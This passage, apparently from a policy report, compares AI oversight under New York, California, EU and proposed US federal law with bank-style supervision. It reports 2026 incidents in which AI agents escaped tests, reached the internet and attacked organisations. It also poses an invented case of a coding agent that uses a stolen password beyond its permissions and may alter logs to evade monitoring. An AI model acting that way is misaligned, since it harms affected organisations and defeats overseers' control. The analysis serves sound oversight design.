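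Many states may soon have such reports to share. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, sees signs of a consensus on published safety frameworks. Its *Toward a Federal Framework* lists bills in Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts with the same core priorities as the California and New York laws.

The Trump administration wants to stop the spread of state AI laws. In December 2025 the president issued an executive order to create a task force that would challenge these laws in court, and a White House official told Spangler that "the most restrictive States should not dictate national AI policy". An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so New York's law will stay in force unless a court blocks it or Congress overrides it.

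### The European Commission's powers

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, lets officials examine models as well as documents about them. It covers companies that put general-purpose models on the European market, wherever they are based. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of New York's threshold. The developer must notify the Commission, the EU's executive body, within two weeks of the model reaching that figure or of learning that it will.

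Developers of these models have to test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and then assess and reduce the systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the models and the computers they run on. These duties began on 2 August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, and its AI Office carries out most of the enforcement.

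An investigation might begin with a request for information. The Commission can demand the documents that the Act requires a developer to keep and anything else it needs to judge compliance. It can fine the developer for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, so the developer has an enforceable duty of candour, but only when responding to a request.

The AI Office can conduct its own evaluation of the model if the developer's answers are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, especially after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It may hire outside experts and require access to the model, including its source code, through the programming interface or other technical means. New York's office has no comparable powers.

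The Commission can then require the developer to comply with its duties. If an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can require safeguards. It can also restrict a model's availability or require the developer to withdraw or recall it. Before acting, officials may discuss the problem with the developer, which can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. American bank supervisors similarly agree on corrections before they issue an order.

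EU fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, about 200 times the nominal maximum for a repeated violation in New York. The company has a right to be heard before it is fined, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

### The code of practice

The Act's duties are broad, so independent experts drew up a code of practice in 2025 to explain how a developer could meet them. Signing the code is voluntary. A company that follows it can use it as evidence of compliance, and one that doesn't must show that its own methods are adequate. This gives companies less protection than the safe harbour in Ofcom's codes.

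OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025. Meta refused, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Under that chapter, developers write a safety framework, much as they do in California and New York, but they give the EU's AI Office access to it with few redactions. They also send the office a report on each covered model explaining why they consider its risks acceptable, so officials see the reasoning behind a release as well as a public summary.

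The code defines serious incidents more broadly than New York law does. Signatories agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, including the theft of model weights, even if nobody is hurt. They also agree to divide responsibility for systemic risk among their directors, executives and internal auditors, and to give them enough staff and authority. This is the closest any AI regime has come to the British rules for bank managers, but the Commission does not approve the people responsible and cannot fine or ban them personally.

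### The planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission's first major use of its powers concerns the escapes of summer 2026. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July, and Anthropic said its model Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reported that the AI Office was looking into both companies in October. The Commission wanted more detail about the breaches and whether they had affected any organisations in the EU.

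On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that officials had so far "only sent requests for information", and reports that they were still assessing the replies. The Commission had therefore not yet accused OpenAI or Anthropic of breaking the law, or announced an evaluation or a fine.

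Its main legal problem is that the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both companies' agents escaped during tests. Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers the incidents. According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission might treat them as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

That argument has some support. Developers have to deal with systemic risks throughout a model's life, and the code's signatories accept that this work starts during development. A developer that already sells related models might also have learned something from the escape that belonged in those models' risk assessments. But most of the OpenAI agents were copies of an unreleased research model. If a court reads the exemption broadly, the Commission could demand the source code of a released model and still have no authority over a more capable one inside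 the same company. New York has much weaker powers, but its Act explicitly requires developers to assess and report internal use.

### Congress and the power to stop a release

Federal legislators disagree about who should check a developer's work and what should happen if the results are bad. The Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the most detailed proposal in the House of Representatives, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July 2026 with five original cosponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill would require model cards (published descriptions of a model), risk-management frameworks, incident reports, continuing assessments and independent audits, with requirements that depend on the developer's size.

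The FRONTIER Act would cover companies based on how much they invest in AI research and development, as Ball and Ramakrishnan recommended a year earlier. It would also set national standards to avoid differing state rules. Its independent audits would provide a check that New York's Act lacks, but the history of credit ratings suggests that their value would depend heavily on who chose the auditors.

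In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), which would have the government test AI models. The Department of Energy, which runs America's nuclear weapons laboratories, would house the testing programme. Developers would have to take part before releasing any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and hand over its code, training data and weights on request. A company that refused would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

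After the summer's escapes, Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they wrote in a letter quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Government testing avoids the conflict of interest in audits that companies pay for, but a federal store of model weights would be as attractive a target for spies as the evaluator in the FINRA-style plans.

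Another group of senators has been negotiating a bill based on a duty of care. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report that relied mainly on two Senate aides. Developers would have to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and the government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe. A company could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws.

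The negotiators are Republican majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. In mid-September they had not published a text and were still discussing how much power the government should have. They also disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar said any agreement had to require developers to test their models with government experts.

Anthropic has written its own bill. Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October, and safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Under the draft, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could stop a model only by proving to a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic called this provision "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic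 to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

The Senate negotiators' draft would let officials block a model before a court reviews their decision, whereas Anthropic's draft would require them to persuade a judge first. Suppose officials conclude on a Monday that a model due for release on Wednesday could help hackers shut down hospitals. Under the Senate draft, they could block it on Tuesday, and it would normally stay off the market while the company sued. Under Anthropic's draft, they would have to persuade a judge by Wednesday that a catastrophe was imminent, using tests that experts still disagree about. If they failed, the company could release the model, and a later victory in court would achieve little if the company had published the weights.

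Anthropic's version protects better against the kind of pressure the FCC put on ABC, because an official could not keep a product off the market just by opening a case. Allowing a short emergency suspension with a quick court hearing would keep much of that protection.

A narrower House bill by the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran would require developers to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or completely shut down a covered system after release. New York's governor has said that her state could look into a similar "kill switch". Such a requirement would help regulators mainly if they also had the power to order a shutdown.

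All these proposals face resistance from Republican leaders. In September the House speaker, Mike Johnson, said Congress should "not smother American innovation" and indicated that the House would not act before its recess, which lasts until after the November elections. President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a "hoax". Most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate, so any bill would need support from both parties.

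The clauses that override state law could take effect before the new federal powers do. If Congress cancelled New York's reporting duties on the day a bill passed, but a federal agency took two years to hire staff and write rules, nobody would receive the reports in between. Legislators could avoid this by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement had started.

### The laws and bills compared

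| | New York | California | European Union | Federal bills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration or licence | Large developers must register, but need no approval | None | Developers notify the Commission of models with systemic risk | Hawley–Blumenthal: compulsory testing programme before release |
| Access to information | Incident reports within 72 hours, and quarterly summaries on internal use | Incident reports within 15 days, and summaries on internal use | Documents, answers to questions, and access to the model | Hawley–Blumenthal: code, data and weights. FRONTIER Act: independent audits |
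| Official discretion | Can write rules, but cannot order one company to fix a weakness | Very little | Can require safeguards or restrict a model | Senate draft: could block a release. Anthropic's draft: only a court could |
| Individual responsibility | Named contact people | None, but the law protects whistleblowers | The code asks companies to assign risks to executives, without personal penalties | Hawley–Blumenthal: none. Others unclear |
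| Funding | Levy on large developers | State budget | EU budget | Hawley–Blumenthal: federal budget. Others unclear |
| Sanctions | Up to $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for not registering | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; withdrawal of a model | Hawley–Blumenthal: at least $1 million a day. Senate draft: a blocked release |

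## Which duties and powers carry over to AI developers

New York's new office can read what a developer writes about its internal models, but it cannot send anyone to check whether it is accurate. A legislature could go further and give an AI regulator the powers of a bank examiner. Whether that would be wise depends on how much AI companies resemble banks in the ways that make examiners useful.

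### The case for discretion

Peter Wills makes the fullest argument for doing so in a 2025 paper and a summary he wrote for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. He starts from the premise that officials do not know which of the possible harms from advanced AI will occur, and he describes the most serious ones as still speculative. A legislature that wrote detailed rules now could easily burden harmless research and miss the real danger.

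The technology also changes fast, so a rule that suits one generation of models may be irrelevant to the next. Developers know far more about their systems than any government does, but governments supervise aviation, nuclear power and medicines, where companies have the same advantage.

Wills concludes that supervision suits these conditions. Officials can start with light oversight, learn how the industry works, and tighten control if they find serious risks or evidence of wrongdoing. Discretion also gives companies a reason to cooperate, because those that are open with their supervisors can expect gentler treatment.

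The law would ban companies from training a model with more than a set amount of computing power unless they submitted to supervision. Supervised companies would report regularly on their activities, safety measures and test results. At first the supervisors might do little more than pass good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a release, require changes to the model or, in an extreme case, revoke the company's licence. They could also stagger a release to give institutions responsible for public safety time to prepare.

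An official who knows less than the company is badly placed both to write rules and to use discretion well. Supervisors can learn on the job, but the new team supervising Silicon Valley Bank needed months to do so.

After the escapes at OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026, the claim that the worst risks are speculative is also out of date. The escapes strengthen the case for oversight, but they also leave less reason to put off rules on subjects such as how to isolate a test from the internet.

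*Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* sets three conditions for using supervision. The government's aim must matter more than the risks of giving officials discretion, supervision must be capable of achieving that aim, and other kinds of regulation must be inadequate. The last condition is the hardest to establish. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a different approach, modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration. Developers would have to put frontier models through technical testing, as manufacturers do with aircraft.

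Supervisors need to examine the company as well as test each model, because a model can do damage before its release, as the Hugging Face attack showed. Amodei (2026) also writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the danger of losing control depends on how carefully developers train a model and whether they are willing, or required, to hold it back. An examiner can investigate these factors, which a test of the finished model cannot fully assess.

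### Few firms and high stakes

Governments assign permanent teams of supervisors to individual nuclear plants and very large banks, but not to most other companies. Michael Bennett suggests why in his essay on dedicated continuous supervision. Companies learn to meet predictable reporting requirements without becoming any safer, and an official who can ask for anything is harder to fool. Banks and nuclear plants are also too complicated for an occasional visitor to understand, and their condition can worsen quickly between scheduled inspections.

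Such teams are expensive, so they make sense only if an accident would do great damage and there are few companies to watch. The United States has 54 nuclear plants. Bennett counts 8 bank holding companies under the Federal Reserve's fullest supervision, and three to six American companies at the AI frontier.

AI fits most of these conditions well. The exception may be gaming, since he is not sure what, besides the money at stake, makes it worse in some industries than in others. He also warns that governments may supervise banks and nuclear plants this way because of politics and the fear of dramatic accidents, rather than for good reasons. The study of thrifts in the 1980s is better evidence, since it shows what happened when most of the supervisors left.

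Bennett would let supervisors see whatever an AI company's own safety team relies on. This would include records of a model's reasoning, logs of its output, versions of the model without safeguards and, if necessary, the training data. Supervisors would rarely need the training algorithms, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. He expects them to work mostly at a distance, so they would not need offices at the company. The OCC tends to station staff permanently at large banks, while British regulators tend not to.

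### Principles first, rules later

Even a supervisor with wide discretion needs a legal standard to apply. That standard could be a principle, such as a requirement that developers reduce the risks from their models to an acceptable level, or a rule, such as a specific test that each model has to pass. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares the two. Rules are easier to enforce and make it clearer to companies whether they comply, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better but are harder to enforce.

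One proposal is for AI regulation to begin mostly with principles, while regulators and independent experts closely watch how developers apply them. Regulators would also urgently build up their own expertise. A developer might have to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough. As good practice emerged, regulators would turn more of the principles into rules.

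Schuett and colleagues examine nine safety practices and think that requirements could already be fairly specific about what developers report on their models, how outsiders report ordinary software flaws, and how to mark AI-generated material, but that requirements on preventing misuse should stay general. For instance, a standard could specify how well a model must resist attempts to bypass its safeguards without prescribing a technique.

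The proposal rests on seven assumptions:

- The risks are poorly understood and change quickly.
- Many safety practices are still new.
- Developers are best placed to invent better ones.
- Developers' incentives differ from the public interest.
- Regulators lack expertise and information.
- Regulators can judge a company's methods more easily than they can write detailed rules.
- Frontier developers can cope with legal uncertainty.

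Schuett and colleagues accept that a more rule-heavy approach might be better if any of these assumptions is wrong. The plan depends most on regulators' ability to judge. If officials cannot tell a sound safety case from a merely persuasive one, a principle leaves the company to decide for itself what is safe. The conflict between profit and the public interest could favour rules, because officials cannot trust companies to choose their own methods, or principles, because companies would find ways round the rules.

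American nuclear regulation moved in the opposite direction, from concrete rules to principles, but its regulators had in-house experts to write those first rules. New York abandoned its ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, and it had not created a supervisor that could tell each company what the ban meant in practice. This suggests that a general duty is easier to defend when such a supervisor exists.

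### Evaluators without a veto

Anthropic is trying a voluntary form of supervision. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, September 2026) reported that the company was giving outsiders permanent access to examine its safety practices. Its chief executive cited bank supervision as a precedent. *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese summary of a CNBC report, says the evaluators would have much the same access as Anthropic's internal risk teams and could publish their findings with limited redactions.

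Julie Andersen Hill, a banking scholar and dean of the University of Wyoming's law school, told CNBC that bank examiners have far more power than Anthropic's evaluators, who can only investigate and report. She said that if AI companies chose the evaluators, controlled what they saw and could ignore their conclusions, the arrangement would look much like an internal compliance department. Albert Ziegler, who leads a team testing unreleased models at the security company XBOW, agreed that evaluators have no veto. But he thought that before a company decided to release a model, they could make it face risks it had missed.

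*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving evaluators three things that Anthropic's plan lacks. They would be paid from a fund shared by all participating developers and run by an independent body. They would have a written procedure for taking a concern to a senior executive, then the board, then the independent body, with a time limit for each step. Someone who did not report to the chief executive could stop a training run above a stated size, the release of a model above a stated capability level, or the use of agents outside a closed test environment.

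Developers could agree to all this by contract before any law required it. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that American banks once supervised one another by agreement. Before the Federal Reserve existed, New York's clearing house inspected its members and could suspend or expel any that fell short. Expulsion harmed a bank because banks used the clearing house to settle payments with one another. An AI company, by contrast, can train and sell models without its rivals' cooperation, so it would lose less by leaving such an agreement.

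Legal powers don't guarantee effective supervision either. The Swiss regulator FINMA had broad powers over Credit Suisse and raised concerns about the bank for years, but it never used its strongest powers before the bank collapsed in 2023.

### Danger without a unit of measurement

A bank supervisor can compare a bank's capital with its risk-weighted assets, and a nuclear inspector can ask how likely core damage is at a reactor. There is no agreed measure of how dangerous an AI model is. Mehta's scoring system is an untested attempt at one.

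Bennett gives the best reply, and thinks the lack of a measure makes flexible supervision more attractive than fixed rules. Supervisors mostly judge how a company manages risk, and they don't need to calculate the danger before asking who approved a model's access to other systems. They can also see more than an outside tester. Ziegler says outside tests can show whether a model can do something dangerous. To judge the whole system, a tester may also need to see its tools, permissions, security controls and logs.

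Officials could also begin by measuring human oversight of automated research rather than its danger. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law published in August 2026 by an American advocacy group, would require developers to report every quarter on how much of their own research they had automated. They would state what share of their computing power went to autonomous work and what share of the results a person had checked. If the level of automation changed materially between reports, they would have to report the change within four business days. An auditor could verify these figures, but they would not show whether the work was safe.

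Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest publishing how long each new system took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. A widening gap between the two would only be a sign that a developer might be starting on its next system before anyone had dealt with the problems found in the last one. Rosenbacke and colleagues do not treat either figure as a measure of safety.

The objection therefore applies to decisions about whether a particular model is safe enough, but not to examinations of a company's controls. Two competent officials could reach opposite conclusions about the same release, and neither could show that the other was wrong. The company might then suspect favouritism or political pressure, and a court would have little basis for reviewing the decision.

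### Staff, secrets and irreversible harm

AI companies pay far more than governments usually do. Wills hopes that some experts will accept less money in return for public service and real authority. ARI would also use the special hiring and pay rules of a national laboratory. If the regulator assigned about 20 people to each of six frontier developers, as the New York Fed did for its largest banks, it would need 120 people. Even at $1 million each, they would cost $120 million a year, less than a tenth of FINRA's budget. A levy on the developers could cover that, so this objection holds only if legislators refuse to pay competitive salaries.

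Spies would also target supervisors, as they would the evaluator in a FINRA-style plan. Bennett would have supervisors inspect a model's internals only at the company's offices, so that the weights never left. This answers most of the objection. The supervisors' notes would still describe weaknesses that an attacker could use, but a developer's internal security reports carry the same risk.

Irreversible harm is a harder problem, because nobody could undo the spread of a pathogen or an escaped model. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that people control an irreversible decision only if somebody can prevent it. Findings like those bank examiners write would be far too slow to do that.

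A legislature could answer this by requiring approval before a few especially risky steps and by adding an emergency power. Under the ARI plan, named senior officials could immediately halt the development, internal use or release of a model. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. This power would be quick enough for many emergencies, provided somebody noticed the danger in time. At OpenAI, engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026, but nobody understood its wider significance until an audit in July.

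### Models and companies out of reach

Rosenbacke and colleagues write that once a developer has published a model's weights, there is "no company for a supervisor to sit inside". Refusing permission before publication would work, but the objection still applies to every open model already in circulation.

Foreign developers raise a similar difficulty. In *Regulating AI Development*, a paper for the Hoover Institution, Koonin (2026) argues that governments can broadly regulate the use of AI within a country, but that traditional regulation is much weaker against the development of more capable systems around the world. Strict supervision at home might also slow domestic companies while foreign ones catch up.

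A government can at least require AI developers to accept supervision in exchange for access to its market, as the European Union partly does. Countries might later agree on common standards, as bank supervisors from 28 jurisdictions do in the Basel Committee. Even rivals have accepted inspection. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the American and Soviet decision in 1987 to open missile sites to each other's inspectors. Some duties would also help a country keep its lead. For example, a duty to guard model weights would make them harder for a foreign government to steal.

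None of this lets a national supervisor examine a model that a foreign company uses only in its own country. That part of the objection has no good answer without an international agreement. A country still has reason to supervise its own developers, because their accidents could hurt its people too.

### When the government is also a customer

Governments increasingly rely on the companies they would regulate. An agency that uses a model for defence or intelligence may not want a supervisor to delay the next version, and officials may overlook faults in a supplier they need. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* already leaves a gap here by excluding risks from lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, so developers need not assess them.

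Governments also borrow from the banks they supervise, and they have addressed this conflict of interest by giving supervisors some independence from the treasury. A legislature could likewise keep the AI regulator separate from the departments that buy AI. Rosenbacke and colleagues also propose that agencies disclose that a record of each important decision exists, even when its contents are classified.

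This reply is now weaker in the United States. If a president can dismiss the heads of most agencies at will, as the Supreme Court's June 2026 ruling suggests, the same person controls both the customer and the regulator. The objection still applies there unless Congress finds another way to protect the regulator, perhaps through inspectors who report to Congress.

### An internal agent exceeds its limits

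An invented incident shows how differently the regimes would work. On Monday 1 March 2027, a security engineer at a large developer finds that an unreleased coding agent exceeded its permissions over the weekend. The company had allowed the agent to edit one set of files, but it found an employee's password and used it to start a job on a separate group of training computers. Nobody was hurt, the agent did not reach any outside system, and the company switches the agent off.

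**Bank-style examination.** Under a duty of candour like the PRA's, the company would have to tell its supervisors about the incident promptly, because they would reasonably expect to know about it. American examiners might find it themselves in internal reports, some of which reach them daily. They could request the logs that week, interview the engineer and ask the company to keep the agent switched off. If it refused, they could issue an urgent finding and then an order limiting what its agents may access. An order might take months, as at SVB, so the early pressure would be informal.

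A compulsory industry body like FINRA could send examiners, impose penalties and require its members to report such incidents. If courts followed the reasoning in the Alpine case, a public official would have to review any order that threatened the company's survival before the order took effect. The body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would also set reporting rules, but no law would make the company obey them. Under Hassabis's proposal, reviewers would see the agent up to 30 days before its release. They might never hear of an agent that the company kept for its own use.

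Under a broadcast-style licence that didn't require a report, the regulator might learn nothing until someone complained or the licence came up for renewal, perhaps years later. It could then fine the company, shorten the next licence term or refuse renewal. It would have a strong case if the company had lied to it, but none of these powers would restrict the agent in March.

**An Ofcom-style duty.** Britain's present law would not apply, because the agent has no outside users. If Parliament extended the duty to internal models, the company would have to reassess the risk and record any new safeguards, but it might not have to send that record to anyone. The regulator would learn of the incident if it asked or an employee told it. It could then demand documents and commission an expert's report at the company's expense. After a provisional and a final decision, it could fine the company and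 order it to take particular steps. Ofcom's investigation of X had gone nearly eleven months without a provisional decision. Ofcom's strongest power, asking a court to have a service blocked, would have no effect on a model that nobody outside the company can use.

**Under New York's law**, what the company had to report, and when, would depend on how it classified the incident. The 72-hour deadline in the New York State Legislature's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) would start only once the company had good reason to think the incident was critical. The agent's use of a stolen password might not qualify as critical. If the agent had also altered its logs to escape monitoring, in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe, the company might have to report the incident by Thursday 4 March. Otherwise DIGIT might first learn of it from a quarterly summary, and only if the company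 had included it in an assessment of catastrophic risk. DIGIT could ask questions and inform the attorney general, who could sue over a missing report. Neither could order the company to keep the agent switched off, though the attorney general might ask a court for help under older laws.

Bank-style examination does best because officials can look into the incident before anyone has decided how serious it is. In the actual OpenAI case, engineers noticed the first unauthorised traffic in May, but New York's deadline might not have started until the July audit. An examiner reading the same reports in May could have asked about the traffic, but might not have understood it any sooner than the engineers did.

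### Sorting the devices

The duties and powers that deal with people, records and access carry over most easily, because AI companies have all three. Those that depend on a threshold or a score cannot carry over until someone can measure the right thing. Others solve a problem that AI companies do not have, or create a new one.

| Device | How well it transfers | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of candour | With little change | Documents can prove that a company hid something, however dangerous its models are |
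| Examination of internal controls | With little change | Examiners can check access lists, approvals and the independence of testers |
| Findings with deadlines | With little change | Many weaknesses, such as shared passwords, have a clear correction |
| Named responsible executives | With little change | Someone in the company already makes each important decision |
| Reviews across several companies | With little change | Officials can ask every developer the same question about security |
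| Failure plans | With little change | Developers can go bankrupt, and someone must then guard the weights |
| Compulsory industry levy | With little change | The companies are few and rich, and the law can fix their shares in advance |
| Approval of each model before release | Needs an AI measure first | Officials need a defensible standard for passing or failing a model |
| Supervisory ratings | Needs an AI measure first | Different examiners must be able to score companies consistently |
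| Automatic restrictions | Needs an AI measure first | The trigger has to track danger, and companies must not be able to manipulate it |
| Codes with a safe harbour | Needs an AI measure first | Nobody should get legal protection for safeguards that may not work |
| Capital buffers | Does not transfer | No reserve absorbs harm from AI as capital absorbs losses |
| General public interest duty | Does not transfer | Frequencies are scarce and AI models are not, and officials could use the duty to influence what models say |
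| Licence terms lasting years | Does not transfer | A model's abilities can change within months |
| Confidentiality for every finding | Does not transfer | It exists largely to prevent bank runs |

Licensing carries over only in part. Wills would require companies to submit to supervision as a condition of training large models, which needs only a rule about which companies are covered. That rule could use computing power or spending, though both are flawed measures. A licence that certified each model as safe would need a way to measure safety, which nobody has.

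Bank supervisors' duty of confidentiality should also carry over only in part. An AI company has no depositors who might start a run if examiners criticised its testing, so an AI supervisor could publish much more than a bank supervisor does, such as the number of findings each developer has failed to fix on time. It would still have to withhold details that could help an attacker, at least until the company had fixed the weakness. Publication would help deter regulatory capture and let investors and customers put pressure on a developer that kept missing its deadlines.
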